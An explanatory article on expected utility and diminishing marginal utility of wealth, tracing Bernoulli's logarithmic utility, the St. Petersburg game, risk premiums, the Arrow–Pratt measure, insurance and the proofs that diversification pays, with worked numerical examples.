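# Expected utility, diminishing marginal utility of wealth, and when to spread risk

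## Why average money is a poor guide to risky choices

Under expected utility theory, a person choosing among options with uncertain results should take the one whose outcomes are, on average, best for them. This may not be the option with the highest average payout, because an extra sum of money usually matters less to a person the richer they are. A sure amount can therefore be better than a gamble with the same average payout, and dividing wealth among separate risks can be worthwhile even when it adds nothing to average wealth.

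The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli set out the idea in a Latin paper of 1738, translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). Modesti's *On Specimen Theoriae Novae de Mensura Sortis of Daniel Bernoulli* (2024) describes it as the first published paper to apply mathematics to economics. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the expected utility rule from axioms about preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes the result as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, meaning the choice of good means to one's ends.

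### Expected money

Before Bernoulli, mathematicians ranked gambles by their expected money, or average payout, which is the sum of each possible payout multiplied by its probability. A lottery that pays $100 with probability 0.5, $200 with probability 0.2 and $300 with probability 0.3 has expected money of $50 + $40 + $90 = $180.

The $180 approximates the average payout over a long series of tickets, and no single ticket in this lottery pays that amount. Risks are independent when the outcome of one does not change the probabilities of another. The law of large numbers is the theorem that the average payout of very many independent plays of such a gamble is almost certainly close to its expected money. Jacob Bernoulli, Daniel's uncle, published it in 1713. Modesti presumes that the habit of valuing gambles at their expected money grew out of the theorem, but adds the difficulty that a person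 may play only a few times.

Expected money also does not reflect how spread out the payouts are. The usual measure of spread is the variance, the probability-weighted average of the squared distances between the payouts and the expected money. The lottery above has a variance of 7,600 and a sure payment of $180 has a variance of zero, but anyone who chooses by expected money must be indifferent between them.

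The old rule valued a gamble by its average payout. Bernoulli thought that every proof of it assumed that when two people face identical risks, neither has reason to expect his desires to be more closely fulfilled than the other's. On that assumption, a gamble's value can't depend on who takes it. Bernoulli wanted a rule that let each person estimate his prospects in light of his own finances.

### The utility of wealth

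A utility function assigns each level of a person's total wealth a number for how good that level is for them. It uses total wealth rather than just the gain because the same prize leaves a poor person and a rich person in very different positions. Marginal utility is the utility added by one more unit of money at a given level of wealth. If marginal utility falls as wealth rises, the utility function is concave, meaning that its graph keeps climbing but less and less steeply. If marginal utility is constant, the function is linear, and if it rises, the function is convex.

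The table shows a concave utility function in which every doubling of wealth adds one unit of utility. The zero point and the size of the unit are conventions, as they are on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

| Total wealth | Utility | Utility added by the last $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.00 | – |
| $20,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $30,000 | 1.58 | 0.58 |
| $40,000 | 2.00 | 0.42 |
| $50,000 | 2.32 | 0.32 |

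Expected utility is the average utility of a gamble's outcomes, again weighted by probability. Suppose a person with this utility function owns $20,000 and can choose between $10,000 for certain and a coin toss for $20,000 or nothing. The expected money is $10,000 either way. The sure payment brings her to $30,000, with a utility of 1.58. The coin toss leaves her with $20,000 or $40,000, so its expected utility is ½ × 1.00 + ½ × 2.00 = 1.50, and she does better to take the sure payment. As the last column of the table shows, the first extra $10,000 adds 0.58 to her utility and the second adds only 0.42, so she should not risk the first for an even chance of gaining the second.

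If utility were linear in wealth, the two options would tie. Bernoulli pointed out that expected money is therefore a special case of expected utility. He added that judging choices by expected money stays approximately right when the stakes are tiny compared with a person's wealth, because a very short piece of a smooth utility curve is almost straight.

### Bernoulli's lottery ticket

Bernoulli imagined a very poor man who obtains a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. Its expected payout is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought the man would not be foolish to sell it for 9,000, but that a rich man would be foolish to refuse to buy it at that price. If he was right about both, no rule based only on the ticket's prizes and odds can be right for both men, because it would assign the ticket the same value for each.

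The utility function in the table bears him out. Say the poor man owns 1,000 ducats. Selling multiplies his wealth by ten, which adds 3.32 units of utility. Keeping the ticket gives him an even chance of 4.39 units or none, an average of 2.20. For a buyer with 100,000 ducats the numbers are quite different: the purchase leaves him with either 111,000 or 91,000, so that he stands to gain 0.151 units or lose 0.136 with equal probability, and on average he comes out slightly ahead. The dividing lines are easy to work out. Selling for 9,000 is the better choice for anyone who owns less than 40,500 ducats besides the ticket, and buying at that price is the better choice for anyone who owns more than 49,500. Both men gain by the trade. (Bernoulli went on to explain insurance along the same lines, and to advise merchants to divide their cargo among several ships.)

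### Why Bernoulli chose the logarithm

Many utility curves are concave. Bernoulli chose one by proposing that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. Marginal utility at wealth x is then b/x for some constant b, so a ducat adds twice as much utility at 1,000 ducats as at 2,000. Summing these small additions from a starting wealth a up to a wealth x gives a utility of b log(x/a). This is logarithmic utility, which the table above uses. As Schwarz explains in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, it implies that going from £1,000 to £2,000 adds exactly as much utility as going from £1 million to £2 million.

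Bernoulli argued that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to wealth by comparing two men who live on the income from their fortunes. One has 100,000 ducats and draws 5,000 ducats a year, and the other has the same numbers of half-ducats. Bernoulli thought it clear that a ducat means exactly as much to the richer man as a half-ducat does to the poorer. A ducat is two half-ducats, so it must bring the poorer man twice the utility it brings the richer one.

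The argument is weaker than it looks. The comparison would be trivial if half-ducats bought the poorer man as much as ducats bought the richer, because the two would then live equally well. But bread costs them both the same, so saying that a half-ducat matters as much to the poorer man as a ducat does to the richer assumes the conclusion, that equal percentages of wealth matter equally. Someone could deny this and still accept that marginal utility falls. On a square-root utility function, for instance, a ducat is worth about 1.4 times as much to a man with half the wealth, rather than twice as much, as the equal-percentage rule implies. The comparison makes concavity plausible, but the particular rate at which marginal utility falls is an extra assumption, which Modesti finds too restrictive.

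Bernoulli offered diminishing marginal utility as a hypothesis about what usually happens. He called it "highly probable" and gave an exception. A rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats but needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom may value that sum more highly than a poorer man would. Bernoulli thought such cases exceedingly rare. He also granted that temperaments differ, so one ducat may mean more to one man than many ducats do to another who is less rich but more generous. He set this aside because his theory concerns a single individual at different levels of wealth, although his own argument from the two fortunes compares two individuals. In July 1731 he sent a draft to his cousin Nicolas Bernoulli, warning that "one must not therefore take the thing rigorously" (*Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game*, 2013).

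A bet can be worth taking even if it loses money on average. In an exercise by Schwarz, a traveller has £1.50, but the bus costs £1.70 and the alternative is a 50-minute walk through the rain. A stranger offers to take the £1.50 and toss a coin, paying £1.70 on heads and nothing on tails. The toss returns 85p on average, well below the £1.50 it costs, but the traveller is still right to accept. When someone is just short of the price of something they badly need, a little more money can matter more than the money they already have.

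The logarithm is also awkward at low levels of wealth because it falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Bernoulli dealt with this by counting a person's earning power as part of their wealth. He wrote that, in this sense, only someone starving to death owns nothing at all. A beggar who takes in ten ducats a year would hardly give up begging for a single payment of fifty. If he would do it for a hundred, his wealth is a hundred ducats, however much cash he has.

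### The St. Petersburg game

Daniel Bernoulli was prompted by a puzzle from Nicolas Bernoulli, who had put a version with a die to the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort in 1713. In the version Daniel discussed, Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if the first toss is heads, and the prize doubles with each tails before the first heads, so Paul receives 2, 4 or 8 ducats if the first heads comes on toss two, three or four. The puzzle is how much the game is worth to Paul.

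The chance that heads first appears on throw n is 1/2ⁿ, and the prize is then 2ⁿ⁻¹ ducats, so each possible throw adds half a ducat to the expected winnings. The total is ½ + ½ + ½ + …, which grows without limit, and a person who went by expected money would give all he had to play once. Yet Paul wins a single ducat half the time, no more than two ducats three times in four, and more than sixteen only once in 32 games. Nicolas remarked that no sensible person would pay even twenty coins to play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces the paradox's name to the journal of the St. Petersburg academy, where Daniel's paper appeared.

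Logarithmic utility gives the game a finite and rather small value. In the limiting case where Paul owns nothing else, we can measure utility in doublings of one ducat, so that prizes of 1, 2, 4 and 8 ducats have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The expected utility is ½ × 0 + ¼ × 1 + ⅛ × 2 + 1/16 × 3 + …, which equals 1. That is the utility of two ducats, so the game is worth two ducats to him. The sum stays finite because each further throw halves the probability but adds only 1 to the utility of the prize.

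If Paul has other wealth, each prize is added to it before taking the logarithm. Bernoulli found that the game is then worth about three ducats to a man with ten, about four to a man with 100 and about six to a man with 1,000. For larger fortunes, each doubling of Paul's wealth raises the value by roughly half a ducat, and by that reckoning he would need nearly 300 billion ducats before the game was worth twenty. (Modern versions often start the prizes at two, which is why Schwarz gives £10.95 for a person with £1,000.)

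Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, had reached much the same idea before him. In a letter to Nicolas Bernoulli in May 1728, he wrote that mathematicians value money by its quantity and sensible men by the use they can make of it. He first treated every sum above 2²⁴ coins, about 16.8 million, as worth no more than 2²⁴. The first 24 throws then contribute half a coin each, and all later throws together contribute one more, for a total of 13 coins. Cramer saw that this cap was not quite right, since 100 million gives more pleasure than ten million, though not ten times as much. He then let the value of a sum grow with its square root, so that 40 million pleases twice as much as ten million. The average of the square roots of the prizes is about 1.71, the square root of about 2.9, so the game is worth just under three coins. He doubted this assumption too, but thought it enough to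 have shown that a sensible man need not pay an infinite price.

Cramer applied the square root only to the winnings. As Nicolas noticed, he ignored what the player already owned, so his calculation gives the same 2.9 coins for a pauper and a banker. It could not explain why one man should sell Bernoulli's lottery ticket and another should buy it. Explaining that requires defining utility over total wealth, which was Daniel Bernoulli's own contribution. He learned of Cramer's letter only in 1732, and printed extracts from it at the end of his paper with generous acknowledgement.

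The game is weaker evidence against expected money than its fame suggests, at least if Peter is a real person. If Peter owns 2²⁴ coins, he cannot pay more than that, and the sum Cramer used for his cap then gives the game an expected payout of 13 coins, a price that a well-off player might perhaps consider. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey called anyone who offers the unlimited game a liar. According to the encyclopedia, defenders of the puzzle reply that it is fine to evaluate an idealised game, and that the bank needs only a credible promise to raise whatever finite sum the coin produces. But idealised games also cause trouble for the expected logarithm, which becomes infinite if the prizes grow fast enough. The lottery ticket is better evidence because it involves only two ordinary payouts and an even chance, and choosing by expected money still leads the poor man to a bad decision.

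In April 1732 Nicolas told his cousin Daniel that the theory was most ingenious but did not solve the problem. He had asked what one player justly owes another for the advantage of such a game, which did not depend on the pleasure either would take in the money. According to Daniel, Nicolas did not object to the theory as a way for a man to evaluate his own prospects. Their disagreement is about which question to ask. Paul has no reason to ignore his own fortune when he decides whether to buy a turn, even though a judge setting a fair price for the game has good reason to ignore which player is richer.

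## How diminishing marginal utility puts a price on certainty

People with concave utility will give up some money on average to avoid a risk, even though certainty has no extra value of its own in expected utility theory. They value a sure $10,000 at exactly $10,000, but they value a gamble with an expected payout of $10,000 at less. The difference is the most they should pay to exchange the gamble for a sure $10,000.

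Risk aversion here means preferring a sure amount of money to a gamble with the same expected payoff. A risk-averse person can still prefer the gamble when the sure amount is smaller than the expected payoff, so we need to know how much smaller it is.

### Why the sure amount wins

Suppose a gamble leaves a person with total wealth b with probability p, and a smaller sum a otherwise. Her expected wealth is m = (1 − p)a + pb. Compared with having m for certain, she has a probability p of ending up richer by (1 − p)(b − a) and a probability 1 − p of ending up poorer by p(b − a). Multiplying each amount by its probability gives p(1 − p)(b − a), so in money the expected gain equals the expected loss.

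In utility they don't cancel. Let L be the average marginal utility between a and m, and H the average marginal utility between m and b. The sure amount then has an advantage in expected utility of

p(1 − p)(b − a)(L − H).

If utility is concave, money adds more utility over the lower stretch than over the upper one, so L is greater than H and the sure amount has higher expected utility than the gamble. If utility is linear, L equals H and the two options have the same expected utility. If utility is convex, the gamble has the higher expected utility. *The Theory of Risk Aversion*, on the History of Economic Thought (HET) Website, gives the same proof graphically. A straight line joins the points on the utility curve at a and b, and its height at m is the gamble's expected utility. A concave curve is above the line at m, so the sure amount gives more utility.

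The result holds for any number of outcomes. If W is a person's uncertain wealth and E stands for the probability-weighted average, then for every concave utility function u,

u(E[W]) ≥ E[u(W)].

By Jensen's inequality, when the utility curve is concave, a gamble's expected utility cannot exceed the utility of its expected wealth. The proof uses the straight line that touches the curve at the expected wealth. A concave curve never rises above such a line, so the gamble's expected utility is at most the line's average height over the gamble's outcomes. Because the line is straight, that average equals its height at the expected wealth, which is u(E[W]).

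The converse is also true within the theory. If a utility function were convex over some range, a person would prefer a small gamble inside that range to its average payout. So a person who maximises expected utility is averse to every risk exactly when her utility function is concave, an equivalence that Gollier, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *Risk and Choice*, call a key property of the theory. (People may also dislike gambles for reasons that have nothing to do with the curvature of utility.)

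In 1948, the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage used a partly convex utility function to explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Someone whose wealth is at the point where the curve changes from concave to convex should pay to avoid a loss and also pay for a chance of a large gain. According to HET Website, Harry Markowitz objected in 1952 that very rich people, for whom the curve is concave again, would then never take a fair bet, which fits badly with the existence of casinos. Yaari reports in *Kenneth J. Arrow's Work on Coping with Risk and Uncertainty* that the economist Kenneth Arrow disliked the proposal too. Arrow suspected that gamblers exaggerate very small probabilities. If he was right, buying lottery tickets is poor evidence of convex utility.

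### The certainty equivalent and the risk premium

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed amount of money that a person values as much as the gamble. The risk premium is the gamble's expected payoff minus its certainty equivalent. Both depend on the person's wealth and utility function as well as on the gamble.

Bernoulli calculated them, though not under those names, for two players who each own 100 ducats and each stake 50 on an even chance. Each player will finish with 50 ducats or 150, so the expected wealth is still 100. With logarithmic utility, the certainty equivalent is the geometric mean of the two outcomes, because averaging logarithms amounts to multiplying the numbers and taking a root. It is √(50 × 150), or about 86.6 ducats, so the risk premium is 13.4. For both men, agreeing to play is as bad as throwing away 13.4 ducats, although the game is perfectly fair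 and one of them is bound to win. Bernoulli called this "Nature's admonition to avoid the dice altogether". (He was not counting any pleasure in the play.)

A player who starts with 200 ducats and stakes the same 50 finishes with 150 or 250. His certainty equivalent is about 193.6, so his risk premium is about 6.4, less than half as much as before. Bernoulli concluded that a gambler is more imprudent the larger the share of his fortune he risks.

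Bernoulli also asked how large the possible gain on a 50-50 bet must be to justify the stake. A player who has 100 ducats and stakes 50 needs a possible gain of 100, since the geometric mean of 50 and 200 is 100. If he stakes 90, he needs a possible gain of 900. No gain is large enough to justify staking all 100, because logarithmic utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Bernoulli concluded that anyone who risks his entire fortune is a simpleton. With a square-root utility function, however, a possible gain of 300 ducats would be enough to justify staking everything.

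### The Arrow–Pratt measure

Bernoulli's method requires a new calculation for each bet. In 1964 John W. Pratt published an approximation that separates the size of the risk from the person's attitude to it. Arrow had independently reached the same measure of that attitude and presented it in a Helsinki lecture, which Yaari dates to 1963.

Suppose a person with wealth x faces a small fair bet, one whose gains and losses average zero. The bet has variance σ², and its risk premium π is the certain loss that would be exactly as bad as taking the bet. Marginal utility is u′(x), and u″(x) is the rate at which it changes as wealth rises, which is negative when utility is concave.

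Losing the small sum π lowers utility by about π × u′(x). An outcome of the bet that changes wealth by z changes utility by about z × u′(x) + ½z² × u″(x), where the second term corrects for the curvature. On average the first term is zero, because the bet is fair, and the second is ½σ² × u″(x). Setting the two losses of utility equal gives

π ≈ ½σ² × (−u″(x)/u′(x)).

The ratio −u″/u′ is the Arrow–Pratt measure of absolute risk aversion. Doubling every utility number changes no choices, but it doubles both u″ and u′, so only their ratio stays the same. The premium is a sum of money, so it can be compared between people. Eeckhoudt and Gollier (2013), in *La théorie économique du risque*, contrast it with an earlier measure by Friedman and Savage, the utility a person loses by bearing a risk, which can't be compared between people.

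For logarithmic utility, u′ is 1/x and u″ is −1/x², so the measure is 1/x. Bernoulli's bet of 50 ducats has a variance of 2,500. Half the variance divided by wealth gives a premium of 12.5 ducats at a wealth of 100 and 6.25 at 200. The exact premiums are 13.4 and 6.4, so the approximation is about 7 per cent too low when the player stakes half his wealth and less than 2 per cent too low when he stakes a quarter.

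Although the formula is for small risks, the measure also ranks people's attitudes to large ones. Pratt proved that if one person's measure is at least as high as another's at every level of wealth, then so is her risk premium for every gamble, whatever its size. Square-root utility has a measure of 1/(2x), half that of the logarithm, and its premium for Bernoulli's first bet is 6.7 ducats. (The variance has this role only within expected utility theory. Eeckhoudt and Laeven (2016) show that some rival theories need other measures of spread instead or as well.)

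Pratt's ranking assumes that people's other wealth is safe. Stephen Ross showed in 1981 that it can fail when that wealth is risky, using an example that HET Website works through. Two investors each have an even chance of owning 1 or 0, and each can add a separate bet that is equally likely to win 2 or lose 1 per unit staked. The first investor's best stake is 0.25. Staking slightly more than that would help her if her other wealth turned out to be 0 and hurt her equally if it turned out to be 1. The second investor's marginal utility is the same as hers when other wealth is 1, but ten times hers when it is 0. He should therefore stake more than she does, even though his utility function is more concave.

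### Why a small enough stake is worth taking

The variance of a bet grows with the square of the stake. Halving the stake therefore cuts the risk premium to about a quarter but only halves the expected gain from a favourable bet. The table shows this for a person with logarithmic utility and wealth of 100, who has an even chance of losing her stake or winning 1.2 times as much.

| Stake | Expected gain | Risk premium | Certainty equivalent of the bet |
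|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.00 | 9.77 | −5.77 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 2.40 | −0.40 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

At a stake of 20, the premium exceeds the expected gain, so she should refuse the bet. At 10 she should take it, and the break-even stake is about 16.7. The premium is 24 per cent of the stake in the first row and 3 per cent in the last. Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970), in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, studied a similar pattern in insurance called "size-of-risk aversion", in which people pay a larger percentage above the average loss to insure against larger risks.

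Arrow's result is that a small enough stake in any favourable bet raises a person's expected utility, however risk-averse she is. Suppose each unit staked brings an uncertain net gain X, whose average g is positive. A person with wealth x who stakes s has expected utility E[u(x + sX)]. As s rises from zero, her expected utility initially changes at the rate E[X × u′(x)]. Her present wealth is certain, so u′(x) is a fixed number and the rate equals g × u′(x). This is positive, so a small enough stake raises her expected utility. If the bet were fair, g would be zero and a person with strictly concave utility should stake nothing.

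The proof requires the utility curve to have a definite slope at her present wealth, a condition Matthew Rabin includes when he states the result in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*. If the curve instead has a kink there, so that losing a unit of wealth lowers utility by two units and gaining one raises it by one, a stake of s in the bet from the table changes expected utility by ½ × 1.2s − ½ × 2s = −0.4s, a loss at every stake. But the kink has to be exactly at her present wealth for her to reject the bet at every stake. If she became slightly richer, she would be on a straight part of the curve and should accept the bet at a small enough stake.

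She must also be free to choose the stake. Arrow's result does not imply that anyone should accept a favourable bet that comes in only one size, and it doesn't specify how small the stake must be. Rabin argues that a surprisingly large stake is often small enough, which casts doubt on curvature as an explanation of caution over small sums.

### How risk aversion changes with wealth

Economists usually work with a few families of utility functions, which differ in how the risk premium changes as a person gets richer. Under constant absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′ is the same at every level of wealth, so a person pays the same premium to avoid a given money bet whether she is rich or poor. If she is strictly risk-averse, her utility function can be written as −e^(−cx), where x is her wealth and c is a positive constant equal to −u″/u′. Adding a fixed sum to her wealth multiplies all her utilities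 by the same positive number, so her ranking of money bets doesn't change.

Constant relative risk aversion means that the measure multiplied by wealth, −x × u″/u′, is the same at every level of wealth. A person with this attitude would pay the same percentage of her wealth to avoid a bet that puts a given percentage of it at stake. Logarithmic utility has this property, with a value of 1. At any level of wealth, a person with logarithmic utility would pay up to 13.4 per cent of it to avoid staking half on a fair coin toss. The other utility functions with this property are powers of wealth, such as the square root, with a value of ½, and −1/x, with a value of 2.

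The table gives the exact premium for a fair bet of 50 ducats.

| Utility function | Absolute risk aversion | Relative risk aversion | Premium at wealth 100 | Premium at wealth 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (linear) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| √x | 1/(2x) | ½ | 6.7 | 3.2 |
| log x | 1/x | 1 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| −1/x | 2/x | 2 | 25.0 | 12.5 |
| −e^(−0.01x) | 0.01 | 0.01x | 12.0 | 12.0 |

The last row shows why constant absolute risk aversion is an implausible description of someone whose wealth changes a great deal. Such a person would give up 12 ducats to avoid the toss even if she owned a million. Quadratic utility, a + bx − cx² with b and c positive, is worse because the premium rises with wealth, and Arrow and John Hicks both criticised it for this reason. It also implies that beyond a certain point, more money lowers utility.

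Arrow hypothesized that absolute risk aversion falls with wealth and relative risk aversion rises. Suppose a person divides her wealth between a safe asset and a favourable risky one. If both claims hold, as she gets richer she should put more money into the risky asset but a smaller share of her wealth. The first claim is more secure, because it requires only that a given bet matter less to people who can better afford to lose it. The second rules out Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function, under which the best share to put in the risky asset is the same at every level of wealth.

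### Insuring a cargo

People who buy insurance are paying for certainty. In Bernoulli's example, a St. Petersburg merchant named Caius has bought goods in Amsterdam that will be worth 10,000 rubles if they reach him by sea. Five ships in a hundred are lost at that time of year, so his expected loss is 500 rubles. The cheapest insurance costs 800 rubles, which he considers outrageous.

Whether he should buy it depends on his other wealth, x. If he doesn't insure, he has 19 chances in 20 of owning x + 10,000 and one in 20 of owning only x. If he does, he will own x + 9,200 whatever happens to the ship. With logarithmic utility the options are equally good when

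(x + 10,000)¹⁹ × x = (x + 9,200)²⁰,

which gives about 5,043 rubles. Caius should insure if he has less than that besides the cargo, and take the risk himself if he has more.

Bernoulli then asked how rich a person must be to sell the insurance. An insurer with wealth y will have y + 800 rubles if the ship arrives and y − 9,200 if it sinks. If y is 14,243, those outcomes are 15,043 and 5,043, the same ones Caius faces without insurance when his other wealth is 5,043. The insurer keeps 14,243 by not selling, which is also what Caius would have if he bought the insurance. So an insurer with 14,243 rubles is indifferent, and anyone richer gains by selling at 800.

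Caius and the insurer can both gain from the trade because the same risk carries a larger risk premium for Caius. This holds even though the price is 300 rubles above the expected loss, so that in expected money Caius loses what the insurer gains. Suppose Caius has 3,000 rubles besides the cargo and the insurer has 50,000. Without insurance, Caius has expected wealth of 12,500 and a certainty equivalent of about 12,081, so his risk premium is 419. He should be willing to pay up to 919 rubles, which is the expected loss plus the premium. For the insurer, taking on the same risk at a price of 800 carries a risk premium of only about 54. At that price, Caius is better off by about 119 rubles in terms of certainty equivalents, and the insurer by about 246. Any price from about 555 to 919 would leave both of them better off.

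The Arrow–Pratt approximation is inaccurate here because a shipwreck would cost Caius more than three-quarters of what he owns. It gives a risk premium of 190 rubles, less than half the true figure. The full calculation is necessary when there is a small chance of a ruinous loss.

At a lower price, more people should buy insurance and fewer should sell it. At 600 rubles, Caius should insure if his other wealth is below 20,478 rubles, but an insurer needs at least 29,878. Bernoulli pointed out that no individual, however rich, should sell the insurance for less than 500 rubles. At that price, the insurer would lose money on average and also take on a risk.

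## When dividing wealth among several risks raises expected utility

Caius could get rid of his risk only by paying someone else to take it on. A merchant can reduce his risk without paying anyone by spreading his goods over several ships, provided that using several ships costs no more than using one and that they don't tend to sink together. Dividing a fixed sum among several risks in this way is called diversification.

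### Sempronius and his ships

Bernoulli imagined a merchant named Sempronius who has goods worth 4,000 ducats at home and goods worth 8,000 ducats abroad, which can reach him only by sea. One ship in ten sinks. If he loads everything on one ship, he will own 12,000 ducats with probability 0.9 and 4,000 with probability 0.1. With logarithmic utility, the goods at sea are worth

12,000^0.9 × 4,000^0.1 − 4,000 ≈ 6,751 ducats

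to him. If he puts half on each of two ships and the risks are independent, both ships arrive with probability 0.81, exactly one arrives with probability 0.18 and neither does with probability 0.01. The value of the goods rises to

12,000^0.81 × 8,000^0.18 × 4,000^0.01 − 4,000 ≈ 7,033 ducats.

Bernoulli added that the value keeps rising as the portion on each ship gets smaller, but never exceeds 7,200. The table's remaining entries, for four and ten ships, come from the same calculation.

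| Ships | Expected money from the goods | Chance of losing something | Chance of losing everything at sea | Value to Sempronius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,200 | 10% | 1 in 10 | 6,751 |
| 2 | 7,200 | 19% | 1 in 100 | 7,033 |
| 4 | 7,200 | 34% | 1 in 10,000 | 7,128 |
| 10 | 7,200 | 65% | 1 in 10 billion | 7,173 |

The expected money is the same in every row because each bale has nine chances in ten of arriving, whichever ship carries it. Someone who chose by expected money would be indifferent between one ship and ten. With more ships, Sempronius is more likely to lose something, but any loss will probably be much smaller.

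The risk premium, which is 7,200 minus the value in the last column, falls from 449 ducats with one ship to 167 with two and 27 with ten. The second ship therefore reduces the premium by 282 ducats, and the next eight together reduce it by 140.

Suppose two ships are sailing and Sempronius can either load everything on the first or divide it equally. If both ships arrive or both sink, the choice makes no difference. If exactly one sinks, it is equally likely to be either, so loading everything on the first gives him an even chance of 12,000 or 4,000 ducats, while dividing gives him the average, 8,000, for certain. With logarithmic utility, the even chance is worth only about as much as a certain 6,928 ducats, so dividing the goods raises his expected utility.

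### Why equal shares are best

Two risks are identically distributed when they have the same possible payouts with the same probabilities. Economists who judged investments only by average and variance already knew that dividing a sum equally among independent, identically distributed investments leaves the average unchanged and minimises the variance. The American economist Paul Samuelson started from this result in *General Proof that Diversification Pays* (1967). He proved that if the investments also have a finite average payout, equal shares give the highest expected utility to anyone with a concave utility function. According to *Naive Diversification Preferences and their Representation* (2016), this was the first formal proof of a principle that people had thought they understood.

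Suppose Sempronius puts 6,000 ducats' worth of goods on one ship and 2,000 on the other. If exactly one ship sinks, he ends up with 10,000 or 6,000 ducats with equal probability, instead of the 8,000 he would have with equal shares. If both ships arrive or both sink, the division makes no difference to his wealth. The uneven division is therefore the equal division plus a gamble that sometimes adds or subtracts 2,000 ducats and averages zero. The goods are worth 6,970 ducats to him when divided unevenly, compared with 7,033 when divided equally.

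The general proof shows that every uneven division has this form. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the payouts from putting the whole sum into each of n investments. Equal shares pay the average of these,

A = (X₁ + … + Xₙ)/n.

Any other division pays D = s₁X₁ + … + sₙXₙ, where the shares s₁, …, sₙ add up to 1. Now suppose someone tells us A, but not which investments did well. We have no reason to expect more from one investment than from another, since they are all alike. Their expected payouts given A must therefore be equal, and because they average A, each must be A. The expected payout of the uneven division given A is then

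E[D | A] = s₁A + … + sₙA = A.

So D equals A plus some noise that averages zero whatever A turns out to be. By Jensen's inequality, the expected utility of D for a given A is at most u(A). This is true for every value of A, so

E[u(D)] ≤ E[u(A)].

Adding a fixed amount of other wealth to both sides doesn't change the argument. If utility is strictly concave, equal shares are strictly better unless the two divisions always pay the same.

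The proof uses independence only to make the investments interchangeable, so it also covers correlated investments if swapping any two of them leaves all the probabilities the same, though the gain from dividing may be much smaller. *Stochastic dominance and diversification*, which studies mixtures of two independent risks, mentions two special cases in which we can predict the exact mixture that every risk-averse person will choose. In one, the risks have identical distributions, and in the other, the mixture includes a sure payment.

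Dividing wealth among several risks raises expected utility only if a person holds them at the same time. Samuelson (1997), in *Proof by Certainty Equivalents That Diversification-Across-Time Does Worse...*, considered an investor with constant relative risk aversion who spends half the time wholly in one of two independent, identically distributed securities and half wholly in the other. Her expected utility is the same as if she had stayed in one throughout. The total she divides must also be fixed. *Risk and Uncertainty* points out that an insurer lowers its risk by subdividing it, not simply by insuring more ships.

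### What makes one gamble riskier than another

The proof worked without any particular utility function because the uneven division is riskier than the equal one in a sense that every risk-averse person recognises. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, made this sense precise. They compared several ideas of what it might mean for a gamble Y to be riskier than a gamble X with the same average payout:

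- Y has the same probabilities as X plus noise that averages zero for every outcome of X.
- Everyone with a concave utility function likes X at least as much as Y.
- Y can be obtained from X by moving probability from the middle towards both ends while keeping the average the same, in one or more steps.

They proved that these are equivalent. The first can be explained with lottery tickets. Where ticket X pays $100, ticket Y might pay either $100 or another ticket whose average payout is $100. Jensen's inequality shows that Y can't make a risk-averse person better off than X. Sempronius's ships illustrate the third. If he goes back from two ships to one, 9 percentage points of probability move from 8,000 ducats up to 12,000 and another 9 move down to 4,000.

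This definition leaves many pairs of gambles unranked. If neither of two gambles with the same average is riskier than the other, some risk-averse person prefers the first and another prefers the second. Such disagreements don't arise in Samuelson's theorem because every uneven division is riskier than the equal one.

In *Diversification Preferences and Risk Attitudes*, He, Liu and Wang (2026) prove a result in the opposite direction, without assuming that people maximise expected utility. Given a mild continuity condition, someone who always likes to divide her money between interchangeable risks must dislike every increase in risk in Rothschild and Stiglitz's sense.

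Part of their argument is to take any gamble with bounded payouts and pair it with another that has the same probabilities but pays most when the first pays least. Holding half of each gives the same average payout as the original, with at most half the gap between the highest and lowest payouts. Repeatedly pairing the resulting mixture with its own opposite leaves almost nothing but a sure payment of the average. Someone who likes each mixture at least as much as the one before must therefore like the sure payment at least as much as the original gamble. By the same reasoning, someone who is always indifferent to such divisions must be indifferent between a gamble and a sure payment of its average.

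### When the second asset is different

Few real investments are interchangeable. But if a person with concave utility values two assets equally, she will like any mixture of them at least as much as either one, even if their average payouts differ. Let X be her final wealth if she holds only the first asset and Y her final wealth if she holds only the second. If she moves a share s into the second, concavity ensures that, whatever happens,

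u((1 − s)X + sY) ≥ (1 − s)u(X) + su(Y).

The average of the right-hand side is the expected utility she would get from either asset alone. Dekel (1989) states in *Asset Demand Without the Independence Axiom* that someone who maximises expected utility is risk-averse if and only if she has a preference for diversification.

The case for dividing wealth depends on expected utility, because disliking risk doesn't by itself guarantee that a person will prefer to divide. He et al. give the example of a person who values a gamble at its average minus the fourth root of its variance. She dislikes risk, but values a sure payment of 1 exactly as much as an even chance of 1 or 3. Putting half her wealth in each gives her an even chance of 1 or 2, which she values at about 0.79, less than either option alone.

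What if the second asset is worse than the first when held alone? Suppose she starts with everything in the first asset and moves a small share s into the second. Her final wealth is X + s(Y − X), and as s rises from zero her expected utility changes at the rate

E[u′(X)(Y − X)].

If this is positive, she gains by moving a little wealth into the second asset. If it is zero or negative, moving more cannot help, because under concavity each further transfer adds no more expected utility than the one before. When the first asset is perfectly safe, the condition reduces to Arrow's result about small stakes, and the second asset only needs a higher average return.

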